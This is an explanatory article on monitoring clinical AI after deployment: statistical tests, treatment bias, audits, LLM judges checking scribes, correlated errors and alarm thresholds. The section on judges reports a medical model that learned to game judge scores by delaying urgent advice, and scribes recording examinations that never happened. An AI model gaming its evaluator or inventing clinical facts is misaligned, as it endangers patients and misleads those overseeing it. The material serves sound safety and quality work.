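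A failure in a small group can take even longer to show in the overall figure. Suppose one in ten patients with the condition is on dialysis, and sensitivity for these patients falls from 85% to 45%. Overall sensitivity drops only to 81%, and it takes about 530 patients with the condition to detect that change. If the hospital tracks dialysis patients separately, it can detect the failure after about nine of them, or about 90 patients with the condition in all. But the hospital has to choose its groups in advance, and each extra group adds another chance of a false alarm.

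Tracking an earlier outcome can shorten the wait for evidence of a model's accuracy. In their 2022 paper on quality improvement, Feng and colleagues suggest that a team running a model of 30-day survival could also track how well it predicts survival to day five. They call such a measure a "canary". It doesn't have to meet the standards for substitute outcomes in drug trials, because a false alarm leads only to an investigation. Billing codes and the outputs of a second AI system can also serve as provisional labels, but errors in these labels will look like errors in the model.

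### Formal tests and scarce labels

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue that hospitals should replace occasional manual checks with hypothesis tests. They cite a review that found only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools had a plan for surveillance after launch. A hypothesis test assumes that nothing is wrong until the data make this implausible. The hospital states in advance the test's false alarm rate and its chance of detecting a given drop in accuracy, so that others can check and repeat the work.

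The proposal includes three tests of a model's performance:

- The *degradation test* asks whether accuracy has fallen by more than a tolerated amount since before launch.
- The *minimum-standard test* asks whether accuracy is now below a fixed limit, whatever it used to be.
- The *correctness test* marks every prediction right or wrong and asks whether the combined pattern of patient characteristics and errors has changed.

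The correctness test could catch an update that shifts an image reader's errors towards small bleeds. But it compares patient characteristics together with errors, so a harmless change in who comes to the hospital can also trigger it.

The choice of test affects how many labels a hospital needs. The figure of 91 applies if the hospital knows the old sensitivity exactly. If it has to estimate that from past patients, it needs about 200 patients with the condition from each of the two periods. A hospital that tolerates some loss of sensitivity also needs more labels, because the gap it has to detect is smaller. If the minimum standard is 80% and sensitivity has dropped to 75%, the gap is five points, and the test requires about 420 patients with the condition. At 5% prevalence and 100 patients a day, collecting that many takes 12 weeks.

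To reduce the number of labels needed, Dolin and colleagues suggest that clinicians label the most informative cases, such as those on which several models disagree. They cite work in which this kind of selection controlled the false alarm rate and made two-sample tests more sensitive. The hospital then has to weight each case to account for how likely it was to be chosen, because a plain average over a sample full of hard cases understates any model's accuracy. The label-free tests for shifts can also help a hospital decide when to label cases, but they miss some malfunctions, so the hospital still needs some labelled checks on a fixed schedule.

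The case for known error rates is strong, but Dolin and colleagues' article is a position paper and does not report a hospital trial of the whole scheme. A test that raises no alarm is also weak evidence that a model is sound if the test used few labels. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023) reports on DERM, an AI tool that assesses photographs of skin lesions. At a Birmingham hospital trust, one version recognised 133 of 140 melanomas. That is 95%, exactly the target, but the confidence interval runs from 90% to 97.6%. A minimum-standard test would have raised no alarm even if the true figure had been several points below the target.

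A more serious limitation is that the tests do not account for what caused the recorded outcomes. If treatment has changed those outcomes, a valid test can reject a sound model with high confidence. Dolin and colleagues leave questions of cause and effect to later work.

### When good care makes a sound model look broken

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 would deteriorate without extra treatment. The AI flags 80 of these and 120 others. Clinicians treat all the flagged patients and prevent deterioration in half of the 80.

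| | Without the extra treatment | As recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 80 | 40 |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 20 | 20 |
| Sensitivity | 80 of 100 (80%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| Positive predictive value | 80 of 200 (40%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Unflagged patients who stay well | 780 of 800 (97.5%) | 780 of 800 (97.5%) |

The model has not changed, but its measured sensitivity is 13 points too low and its measured predictive value has halved. These errors grow as clinicians prevent more events. If they prevented all 80, measured sensitivity would be zero. A hospital that relied on these figures might retrain or switch off a model that was protecting patients from harm.

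The distortion can also hide a real malfunction. Suppose the model's true sensitivity falls from 80% to 67% just as tired staff stop responding to its alerts. Measured sensitivity stays at 67%, so the monitor does not detect the decline.

A poor model combined with useless treatment could produce the same records as a good model combined with effective treatment. Evaluators can't distinguish the two cases from those records alone, so any remedy has to add information from elsewhere.

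Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated the effect in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. They took a published model and its patient data, added treatments for patients it had flagged, and removed some of the bad outcomes. The AUC fell substantially although the model stayed the same. In further simulations, when the share of patients treated rose by 16 percentage points, measured sensitivity was about 40% below its true value and measured positive predictive value was about 65% below its true value.

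Kopanitsa's results may contain some of this distortion. Preventing events in high-risk patients lowers the calibration slope, and the slope fell most in the deterioration and sepsis systems, whose warnings prompt staff to act. The analysis did not include treatment, so it can't show how much of the fall was a real loss of calibration.

Forecasts of preventable events are affected most, because staff can act on them and change the outcome. A bleed on a scan is there whatever staff do next. But the AI can also influence how an outcome is labelled. The San Diego definition of sepsis depends on antibiotic treatment, so an alert that leads a doctor to start antibiotics could help the patient meet the definition, and the alert would then be counted as correct. When people judge the outcome, hiding the AI's prediction from them helps.

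### Three ways to correct for treatment

#### Monitoring untreated patients

The simplest option is to look only at patients who did not get the extra treatment. Sensitivity measured in this group would be misleading, because many high-risk patients are missing from it. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) show in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* that calibration can still be usable. Among untreated patients with a predicted risk of 30%, about 30% should deteriorate, as long as clinicians choose whom to treat based only on the prediction or on other factors that the monitor takes into account.

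Clinicians usually know more than the record contains. If they leave patients who look well untreated, perhaps only 20% of the untreated patients will deteriorate, ten points below the expected rate. The monitor can still detect a change in the model's accuracy if this gap stays constant. In a simulation where the gap changed when the model's accuracy did, the chance of detection dropped by 30%.

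The team applied the method to a calculator that predicts the risk of nausea and vomiting after surgery. The monitor raised an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic when the model was locked. A version that the team kept retraining stayed well calibrated.

The method works least well when clinicians trust the AI too much. If they treat nearly everyone above a predicted risk of 50%, hardly any high-risk patients remain to be monitored. In the simulations, this greatly delayed detection of changes that mainly affected high-risk patients, but had little effect when the changes affected low-risk patients just as much.

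#### Modelling the treatment

A hospital can instead estimate how many events the AI's alerts prevented and add them back. Ansari and colleagues derive formulas for this, which in terms of counts are

corrected predictive value = (events in flagged patients + prevented events) ÷ flagged patients

corrected sensitivity = 1 − events in unflagged patients ÷ (all events + prevented events).

In the example, these give (40 + 40) ÷ 200 = 40% and 1 − 20 ÷ (60 + 40) = 80%, the true values. The number of events prevented is roughly the treatment's average effect on risk multiplied by the number of additional patients treated. If treatment lowers risk by an average of 20 percentage points and 200 more patients receive it than before the AI was introduced, the additional treatment prevents about 40 events.

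The correction doesn't require withholding alerts from any patient, so it raises few ethical concerns. But it assumes that the analysts have accounted for everything that influences both treatment and outcome, which nobody can fully test. If they assume that treatment prevented 40 events when it prevented none, they will calculate that a model catches 80% of cases when it actually catches 67%. The correction recovered the true values in simulations, but these can't show whether a hospital would estimate the treatment effect correctly. It also applies only to yes-or-no outcomes and one prediction per patient, and it assumes that the AI influences care only through its alerts. *Prediction Under Interventions* (Keogh and Van Geloven, 2024) describes related methods for predicting when an event will happen.

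#### Withholding some alerts

The statistically cleanest solution is to withhold the AI's output for randomly chosen patients and measure its accuracy on them. This requires no model of the treatment, but it allows some deteriorations that alerts would have helped prevent. Suppose again that one patient in ten would deteriorate, and that the hospital wants to detect a fall in sensitivity from 85% to 75%. It needs to observe 91 patients who deteriorate, so it has to withhold alerts for about 910. An AI with 85% sensitivity would have flagged about 77 of the 91, and clinicians would have prevented half of those events. A single check therefore results in about 39 preventable deteriorations.

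Withholding alerts for some patients is hard to defend once a hospital believes that the alerts work. Ansari and colleagues warn that when an AI tool has become part of standard care, patients without its output may be at risk or get less than their fair share of attention. Feng and colleagues note in their 2022 paper on quality improvement that hospital quality programmes normally consider only minor variations on standard care. The comparison is easier to justify ethically before anyone knows whether the alerts help, because it then also measures their benefit.

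### How the design changes what a monitor finds

Even randomised data do not always speed up detection. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compared monitoring designs for a simulated model that predicts unplanned readmission within 30 days. Clinicians could respond to a high risk by booking a follow-up appointment. In one version, they chose freely and mostly followed the AI. In the other, appointments were assigned at random, with odds favouring the AI's recommendation.

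For each kind of data, the team tried three criteria:

1. Average predictive values stay above set limits.
2. Predictive values stay above set limits in each of several chosen subgroups.
3. Predicted risks are not too extreme for any group of patients.

The first two designs use weights to correct for treatment. If only one in five high-risk patients goes without an appointment, each patient without one counts five times. This method fails if every high-risk patient gets an appointment, because there are no untreated patients to weight. That is more likely when the model is accurate and everyone trusts it.

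The team set each monitor's false alarm rate at 10% over 4,000 patients and made the model worse in 12 ways after the first 500. A naive monitor that ignored treatment was the fastest to detect a change that affected all patients, partly because the AI's effect on care had already lowered the measured predictive value. In other cases it was among the slowest.

Of the six designs that allowed for treatment, those using the third criterion consistently detected the change best, and they worked about equally well with and without randomisation. For the other criteria, randomisation helped when the change affected outcomes with an appointment. It slowed detection when the change affected outcomes without an appointment, because randomisation left fewer patients in that group.

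These results weaken the case for withholding care or alerts just to speed up an alarm. With the third criterion, however, an alarm may concern a very small group or mean that the model was badly calibrated from the start, and the statistic is harder to explain to ward staff than a predictive value. The simulations also cover only one type of model and changes that the team chose. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of reviews, still lists auditing calibration and subgroups when labels are late or sparse as a task for future research.

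### Random audits and AI that works without a clinician

When an image already contains the correct answer, a hospital can get labels by having an expert re-examine it. A random audit sample has to include cases that the AI called normal, since staff have little reason to recheck these and missed disease would otherwise go unnoticed. Audits mainly take expert time, and no patient loses care. The hospital needs a plan for recalling patients if the audit finds missed disease. Audits don't solve the problem of prevented events, because an expert can't see a deterioration that never happened.

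Audits matter most when no clinician checks the AI's work. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, consider a UK pathway in which AI would report normal X-rays by itself and radiologists would read the rest. UK radiation rules currently prohibit this because they require a human to sign off every report. The pathway would also end the usual discrepancy audits, which depend on radiologists having read the images. Staff report few incidents involving medical devices, so waiting for complaints would not be enough. Nash and colleagues suggest having radiologists report a random sample of the X-rays the AI called normal.

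They do not say how many X-rays to re-read, but the number determines what the audit can detect. If radiologists re-read 300 X-rays and find no missed abnormality, the true miss rate could still be as high as 1%. Suppose the AI normally misses something in 0.5% of the X-rays it calls normal, and a fault doubles that rate. By the formula above, detecting the change takes roughly 1,600 re-reads, or 16 weeks at 100 a week. If the AI calls 1,000 X-rays normal each week, it misses about 80 extra abnormalities in that time, and the audit finds only about eight of them.

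The radiologists who re-read the images should not know what the AI decided. If the audit pile contains only X-rays that the AI called normal, they will expect normal images and may miss the same abnormalities the AI missed. Mixing the audit cases into the ordinary worklist avoids this. The hospital also has to define "normal", because studies differ on whether it includes harmless or long-standing changes.

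DERM underwent a complete check at two NHS trusts in 2021 and 2022. The tool could recommend discharging patients whose lesions all looked benign. A dermatologist working with the supplier reviewed every such recommendation within 48 hours, although the rules did not require it. Thomas and colleagues' figures add up to 3,344 recommended discharges, of which the reviewers overturned 1,317. Hospital dermatologists then found 12 skin cancers among the overturned cases, all in cases assessed by the older of two versions of the software.

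Reviewing a random tenth of those cases, about 334, would have caught only about one of the 12 cancers. Sampling can measure the miss rate with far fewer reviews, but protecting each patient requires reviewing every case. The reviewers' decisions would also have been a poor substitute for labels. Reviewers disagreed with the AI in 39% of cases, but fewer than 1% of those disagreements led to a cancer diagnosis.

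Even with this check, a cancer that both the AI and the reviewer missed came to light only if the patient returned. DERM's accuracy figures also cover only lesions with a final diagnosis, from patients who consented to research. In *Response*, the DERM team accepts that its critics were partly right about bias from missing cases but maintains that this bias does not substantially undermine the results. The supplier still checks accuracy every quarter, most recently on about 30,000 lesions with a final diagnosis from 11 NHS deployments.

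## Using one AI system to check another, case by case

In the DERM services, an expert checked every output, but few hospitals have enough staff for that. A second AI system can check every output at the moment of use, and if the two systems disagree, the clinician has a reason to look again. A single disagreement only warns about that output, but a lasting rise in disagreements could justify a malfunction alarm.

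### Stanford's Ensembled Monitoring Model

A commercial detector for bleeding in the brain reads a CT scan of the head and answers yes or no. The product is closed, so the hospital can't look inside it to see how certain each answer was. Stanford's Ensembled Monitoring Model (EMM) estimates this from outside. Like D3M, it treats disagreement between models as a sign of likely error, but it needs no access to the detector's internals. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, describe how it works:

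1. The scan goes to the detector and, in parallel, to five other models. The Stanford team trained these separately on 18,370 scans from a public competition and gave them different network designs.
2. Each of the five models returns its own yes or no.
3. The monitor counts how many of the five match the detector's answer. Agreement is therefore 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%.
4. The monitor sorts the case into one of three groups, using the thresholds below.
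5. If the case falls into the "less confidence" group, the radiologist reads the scan in the usual way, without relying on the detector.

| Agreement | Detector reports a bleed | Detector reports no bleed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | More confidence | More confidence |
| 60% or 80% | Similar confidence | Similar confidence |
| 20% or 40% | Less confidence | Similar confidence |
| 0% | Less confidence | Less confidence |

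The team tested the monitor on 2,919 stored scans from its own institution, 45% of which showed a bleed.

| | Detector right | Detector wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five models agree with it | 1,479 (51%) | 138 (4.7%, which the paper gives as 4%) |
| At least one disagrees | 848 (29%) | 454 (16%) |

All five models agreed with the detector on 138 of the 592 scans it got wrong (top right), or about 23%. In each of these cases, the monitor would have presented a wrong answer to the radiologist as more trustworthy, which could add to automation bias. In 117 of them, the detector had missed a bleed.

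Full agreement still makes a "no bleed" answer more reliable. If 5% of scans show a bleed, the test results imply that a "no bleed" answer is wrong about 2.2% of the time, but only about 0.9% of the time when all five models agree with it.

### Where the warnings stop paying

Fang and colleagues weighed the benefit of the "less confidence" warnings against the extra work. They assumed that radiologists would re-read every flagged scan and always get it right. The gain is the relative increase in the accuracy of the detector's positive or negative results after these re-reads. A false alarm is a flagged scan that the detector had already read correctly. The last two columns give approximate counts, calculated from the published percentages and the detector's error rates in the test.

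| Detector's answer | Scans with a bleed | Gain in accuracy | False alarms | Errors corrected per 1,000 scans | Needless re-reads per 1,000 scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed | 30% | 4.7% | 0.89% | 8 | 9 |
| Bleed | 15% | 11% | 0.45% | 10 | 5 |
| Bleed | 5% | 38% | 0.14% | 11 | 1 |
| No bleed | 30% | 3.4% | 1.1% | 23 | 11 |
| No bleed | 15% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 11 | 13 |
| No bleed | 5% | 0.41% | 1.4% | 4 | 14 |

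When the detector reports a bleed, the published gain exceeds the false alarm rate at every prevalence. When it reports no bleed, the gain is clearly larger than the false alarm rate only at 30% prevalence, about equal at 15%, and smaller at 5%. Low prevalence matters in practice because, in a 2024 count at the same institution, 35% of inpatient scans showed bleeds, compared with only 9% of outpatient scans and 6.5% of emergency scans.

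This comparison gives a needless re-read the same weight as a missed bleed. A radiologist might well accept 14 extra re-reads to find four missed bleeds, so each hospital has to decide at what point the warnings are no longer worth the extra re-reads. The more serious weakness at 5% is that the warnings reveal only four of the about 20 bleeds the detector misses per 1,000 scans.

The study did not measure how radiologists respond to the warnings. A later policy brief, *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026), adds that performance differed by sex, age and race, and that each new task needs its own labelled training data. The 2025 paper also suggests tracking agreement over weeks or months. A hospital could use a control chart to plot the share of scans with less than full agreement, so that warnings about single cases also serve as a check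 for malfunctions that needs no labels.

### When the checker makes the same mistake

Of the bleeds that the detector missed, 22% were also missed by all five models. Of the bleeds it found, the published false alarm rates imply that all five missed at most 5%. These shares would be the same if the models' errors were unrelated to the detector's. Very small bleeds and bleeds that resemble something harmless are hard for every model.

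Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for this overlap. If two systems are wrong with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the probability that both are wrong is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose a detector is wrong in 10% of cases and its checker in 5%. In 1,000 cases the detector makes 100 errors.

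| Relation between their errors | Both wrong | Detector errors the checker exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 5 | 95 |
| Correlation of 0.25 | 21 | 79 |
| Greatest possible overlap | 50 | 50 |

A common-cause failure, such as a corrupted data feed, can produce a worse result than the last row shows, because it also raises the checker's own error rate. For example, a dosing tool might make 100 errors, 60 because patients' weights arrive in the wrong unit and 40 because of weaknesses in its own model. A second dosing tool, whose errors are independent of the first's, is wrong in 5% of cases when its data are correct. If it reads the same weights, it repeats all 60 feed errors and catches 38 of the other 40. Halving its 5% error rate would raise the number caught to only 39, while giving it weights straight from the ward scales would raise it to 95.

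Three design rules follow:

- *Separate data path.* The checker should get its data as close to the source as possible, and never from the first tool's prepared inputs.
- *Separate vendor.* Two products built on the same underlying model can share its weaknesses, even under different brand names.
- *Separate training data.* Two models that learned from the same mislabelled scans can repeat the same mistakes.

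EMM only partly meets these rules. Its five models come from a different developer than the detector, but they analyze the same scan, so a scanner fault could cause errors in all six. The detector's training data are secret, and Fang and colleagues could not find out whether the data included the public scans used for EMM.

The first rule probably matters most. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from the same developer or with the same base architecture make more similar errors, which supports using separate vendors. It also reports more similar errors among more accurate models, so buying two accurate products does not guarantee that their errors will be independent. In tests on true-or-false claims, Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of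 false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly under another way of reading the models' judgements. These were general language models, so the figures may differ for clinical products.

Labels are the surest way to measure shared error, but Gorbett and colleagues also describe a partial test that doesn't require them. The test gives both models two statements, exactly one of which is true, such as "the note records a penicillin allergy" and "the note does not record a penicillin allergy". If both models accept both statements, they share at least one error. The test gives only a minimum for shared error, because it can't detect cases where both models consistently choose the wrong statement.

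### Language models as judges

Independence is harder to achieve for tools that write text. A note writer, or ambient scribe, turns a recorded consultation into a draft clinical note, and a summariser condenses a patient's record. There is no single correct note to compare a draft with, and one vendor's system drafts notes for more than a million consultations a week. Hospitals and suppliers therefore use a *judge*, a second language model that grades the text against written criteria.

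The notes need checking. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the 565 notes. Two of the scribes recorded physical examinations that could not have happened, because the consultations were by telephone. The error rate depended heavily on the reviewing models. When the team changed only those models' instructions, from strict to lenient, the share of suspected errors the models confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. A hospital that edits its reviewing model's instructions can therefore see an apparent change in quality even though the notes have not changed.

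#### How often judges catch errors

At Mayo Clinic, an LLM judge that assessed answers to patients' questions about surgery agreed with physicians on 93.1% of 1,285 interactions, according to *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*.

In *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) found much wider variation at a German university hospital. They asked six models to find errors in letters to cancer patients. The best set-up caught 90% of the errors that clinicians had rated major or critical, but raised many false alarms. The worst, which used a model with extra medical training, caught 13%.

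False alarms can be the larger burden when serious errors are rare. Afrasyab (2026), in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, tested an AI judge on 120 AI answers, about eight of which most physicians considered unsafe. The judge caught all of them but flagged 44% of the answers, so only 15% of its flags were right. The perfect detection rate is uncertain because there were so few unsafe answers.

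Missing information is the hardest error to catch. A companion study, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), removed, added or altered a single fact in otherwise correct notes and measured how often a judge scored the flawed note below the correct one, where 50% is chance. Eight judge designs did so 79–94% of the time when a fact had been added or altered, but only 50–63% of the time when one was missing. If a note leaves out an allergy, it has no words for the judge to compare with the transcript, as it would if the allergy were invented.

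Better wording and repeated votes did not solve the problem. It helped to have the judge first list the facts in the transcript, then look for each one in the note. One version of this method caught 24.6% of notes with an omission while flagging 2.7% of correct notes. Another caught 36.9% and flagged 6.2%. Suppose 154 of 1,000 notes lack an important fact, about the rate in the scribe study. The second version would flag 57 of them, along with 52 correct notes, and miss the other 97. Even this may be optimistic, because the flagging thresholds did not transfer to notes from real products, so a hospital would have to reset them on its own notes.

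#### Giving the judge the record

Some language-model tools also act inside the patient record, for example by looking up a potassium result and ordering a replacement dose. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, inserted 416 errors into correct runs of such tools in a simulated record system. The errors included wrong patients, tenfold doses and skipped laboratory checks.

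AI judges that saw only the tool's final answer could not tell faulty runs from correct ones, and flagged 56% of the correct ones. When they also saw the tool's actions and the data it had retrieved from the record, they flagged only 7% of correct runs and caught most of the errors. Adding the tool's own reasoning did not help overall and made judges worse at noticing misreported values. A hospital should therefore give its judge the source data and leave out the tool's reasoning.

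Ghafouri also compared the judges with a program of fixed rules that checked each run against the record.

| Error | Caught by a majority of six judges | Caught by the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped laboratory check | 95% | 100% |
| Misreported value | 35% | 70% |
| Wrong unit | 100% | 30% |
| Wrong drug, test or referral code | 100% | 0% |
| All eight types | 87% | 71% |

Together, the two kinds of checker caught 97%. Adding more judges helped much less, because their errors largely overlapped. On a scale where 1 means perfect separation of faulty and correct runs, six judges together scored 0.85 and the best one alone 0.81. However, the test can't show how many false alarms the rules would raise, because Ghafouri counted a run as correct only if it had passed those rules. Errors are also rarer in real use than in the test. If 1% of runs were faulty, only a quarter of the best judge's warnings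 would be right.

### A judge that becomes part of treatment

An AI judge affects patients if its score decides which notes a clinician reviews, blocks an answer or selects the next version of the scribe. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a judge has become part of the intervention it was meant to measure. The language-model tool that filters COMPOSER's sepsis alerts is in a similar position. A judge that only produces a monthly quality report doesn't affect any patient directly.

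Their example is a scribe that leaves out the instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. If the judge's criteria don't cover follow-up instructions, the note passes. If the team then keeps whichever version of the scribe scores highest, such omissions may become more common while the scores improve. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a study in which a medical model trained on such scores learned to delay the decisive advice, such as calling emergency services, and to recover the lost points by adding other advice.

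The judge can also drift. Its supplier may update the underlying model without changing the product's name, or the hospital may revise the criteria. A fall in scores could then come from a worse scribe, a stricter judge or a different mix of patients. Abou Mrad and colleagues propose three checks to tell these apart:

1. Re-score a fixed set of cases that clinicians have already labelled. The cases never change, so a lasting shift in their scores points to the judge.
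2. Have clinicians review fresh cases, because a fixed set can't show whether the judge still works on current patients.
3. Sample outputs that the judge accepts as well as those it rejects, and hide its verdict from the reviewers.

Combining the first two checks narrows down the cause:

| Scores on current notes | Scores on fixed cases | Clinicians' review of fresh notes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
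| Fall | Unchanged | More errors | The scribe is worse, or the patients are harder |
| Fall | Fall | No more errors | The judge has become stricter |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | More errors | The judge is overlooking a new kind of error |

The third check matters most when a judge starts missing more errors. Suppose 50 of 1,000 notes contain a serious error, and the judge catches 45 of them while also flagging 95 sound notes. If after an update it catches only 25, the number of flagged notes falls from 140 to 120, which looks like an improvement in the scribe. Reviewing only flagged notes would not correct that impression. But in a random sample of 200 accepted notes, the expected number of serious errors rises from about one to about six.

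Sampling rejected outputs reveals the opposite problem, a judge that blocks correct and useful information.

Abou Mrad and colleagues made these proposals in a perspective article and say that their feasibility and benefits still need testing. The first check has some experimental support from outside medicine. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) mixed human-labelled cases into a stream of new ones and had the current judge score both. For the labelled cases, the monitor keeps a running value that starts at 1 and is multiplied by a number above 1 when the gap between judge and human moves in the suspected direction, or by a number below 1 when it moves the other way. If the judge hasn't changed, the chance that one such value ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the team looks at it.

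The method detected an unannounced change of judge model in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the system under evaluation. After a switch to stricter instructions, it correctly identified the judge as the source of the change in 110 of 120 runs. A common alternative, which repeats an ordinary significance test after every new case, raised a false alarm in 75% of streams where nothing had changed. Li also shows that the judge must re-score the fixed cases often enough. Otherwise the stricter judge sets off the alarm for the main system first, and the team starts to repair a working scribe.

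### Comparing tools and results for the same patient

Connected hospitals already have other information that can be used to check an AI tool. If two tools describe the same patient, some of their outputs should agree. When a CT detector flags a bleed but the record summary lists the scan as normal, at least one is wrong or out of date, and a person has to find out which.

The most useful comparisons are between tools that rely on different inputs. In the earlier example of a wrong weight unit, a man's calculated kidney clearance fell from 89 to 40. Many laboratories also report an estimate of kidney function that uses creatinine, age and sex but not weight. For this man it would be about 86, more than twice the faulty figure. Comparing the two would reveal the wrong weight but not a wrong creatinine value, because both calculations use creatinine.

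One mismatch proves little, because the two estimates can legitimately differ in a very heavy or very thin patient. But a unit fault would shift the ratio between them for every patient on the same day, and a control chart of that ratio would show the jump.

A later laboratory result can check an AI output in the same way. If a tool estimates potassium from a heart tracing, the next blood test shows how close the estimate was. In home care, a laboratory glucose result can check the sensor reading that an insulin-dosing tool used. The two measurements must be taken close together, because treatment or a meal can change the true value between them. Patients who get blood tests are also not typical, and some are tested only because the AI raised a concern. A hospital can reduce this problem by using tests it would have done anyway.

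There is little published evidence on how often comparisons between clinical tools catch malfunctions. Ghafouri's rules, which compared reported values with the record, worked only on simulated tasks. But following one patient over time can reveal a fault that checks on whole populations miss, such as a swap of two patients' complete sets of results. If a patient's creatinine rises from 0.8 mg/dL yesterday to 3.1 today with no sign of kidney injury, the laboratory has a reason to check whether the blood came from that patient.

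## Setting alarm thresholds and getting alarms investigated

A hospital that runs feed checks, shift tests and cross-checks on all its AI tools will get far more alarms than it has malfunctions. Suppose it runs ten checks a day on each of 50 tools, and each check has a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000. In a 30-day month, that makes 15,000 checks and about 15 false alarms. If one real malfunction begins each month and the checks catch 90% of them, the share of alarms that are real is

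0.9 ÷ (15 + 0.9) = 5.7%.

About 17 in 18 alarms are therefore false. Even catching every malfunction would raise the share of real alarms to only 6.3%, because malfunctions are much rarer than checks. The hospital has to reduce false alarms instead, and most ways of doing so delay real ones.

### Stricter limits and repeated signals

The table compares five alarm rules for the same hospital. Each check produces one number a day, which follows a normal distribution and doesn't depend on the previous day's number. A large fault shifts that number by four standard deviations and a small one by two. The hospital misses the 10% of malfunctions that none of its checks can detect, such as a swap of two patients' results. The alarm rule therefore affects only how soon the hospital catches the rest.

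| Alarm rule for each check | False alarms a month | Share of alarms that are real | Average delay, large fault | Average delay, small fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day beyond a 1-in-1,000 limit | 15 | 6% | 1.2 days | 7 days |
| One day beyond a 1-in-10,000 limit | 1.5 | 38% | 1.6 days | 23 days |
| One day beyond a 1-in-100,000 limit | 0.15 | 86% | 2.5 days | 85 days |
| Two days running beyond a 1-in-100 limit | 1.5 | 38% | 2.2 days | 10 days |
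| CUSUM, one false alarm per 10,000 days | 1.5 | 38% | 1.8 days | 5 days |

With the strictest limit, most alarms are real, but a small fault goes undetected for almost three months. Waiting for a second signal produces as few false alarms as the 1-in-10,000 limit and finds the small fault in less than half the time, although it can never raise an alarm on the first day. The CUSUM finds small faults even faster because it uses the size of every deviation. In real data, waiting for a second signal helps less because a flu wave or a holiday week can push a count beyond its limit for several days in a row.

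Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, set out the theory behind this trade-off. When false alarms are rare, no method can have a worst-case average delay much shorter than

ln γ ÷ I,

where γ is the average number of checks between false alarms and I measures how different faulty data look from healthy data. For a shift of d standard deviations, I is d²/2. The small fault has an I of 2, so with one false alarm per 10,000 checks the bound is 9.2 ÷ 2, or 4.6 days, which is close to what the CUSUM achieves. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds 2.3 ÷ I checks to the bound. That is just over a day for the small fault, but 18 days for a shift of half a standard deviation. A hospital can therefore afford strict limits for obvious faults, but pays heavily for them when a fault is subtle.

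Halme and Koivunen also give a simple rule for setting the limit of a CUSUM that adds up log-likelihood ratios, as the risk-adjusted chart does. With a limit of ln γ, the chart averages at least γ checks between false alarms. This limit is safe but cautious. In the earlier example, the chart with a limit of 4 averaged about 2,500 cases between false alarms, while the rule guarantees only 55. A team can find a lower limit by simulation, as the FAMOS researchers did.

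### Grouping alarms and correcting for many tests

Checks on the same tool share data, so one harmless change can set off several of them. Suppose the 15 false alarms come from five such changes, each triggering three checks. If the monitor groups alarms by tool and day, the team has five false alarms to investigate instead of 15, and the share of alarms that are real rises from 6% to 15% with no added delay. The monitor should also group alarms by shared data source, because a unit error in lactate results can affect every tool that reads them. A second fault on the same day could go unnoticed in the group, so each grouped alarm should list the checks that triggered it.

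A monitor can also combine evidence from several checks before any one of them reaches its limit. Halme and Koivunen describe a method that adds the CUSUM values of all the data streams and raises an alarm when the total is high enough. This suits a shared fault that affects many tools slightly. In their simulation of 100 streams, the fastest method depended on how many streams had changed, so a hospital may need two methods to quickly detect both a broken tool and a broken shared feed.

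Statisticians also correct directly for the number of tests. In *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025) distinguish three quantities that a monitor could limit: the probability of any false alarm, the expected share of alarms that are false, and the expected number of false alarms.

To limit the chance of having any false alarms in a day to 5%, the hospital can divide 5% by its 500 daily checks. Each check can then have at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm, as in the second row of the table.

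The expected share of alarms that are false is called the *false discovery rate*. The usual way to control it is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Each day, the monitor sorts the 500 p-values from smallest to largest and finds the highest rank k at which the p-value is no more than

target rate × k ÷ 500.

The procedure then raises an alarm for the k smallest p-values. With a target of 10%, a single unusual result needs a p-value of 1 in 5,000 or less, but if 20 checks give unusual results together, 1 in 250 is enough for each. The procedure therefore becomes more sensitive when a shared feed breaks.

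When faults are rare, most alarms can be false even if the false discovery rate is held at 10%. On a day when nothing is wrong, every alarm is false, and the procedure raises at least one on about 10% of such days. That makes about three false alarms a month against 0.9 real ones, so only about 23% of alarms are real. The 10% guarantee still holds because it averages the proportion of false alarms over all days, and the many days with no alarm count as zero.

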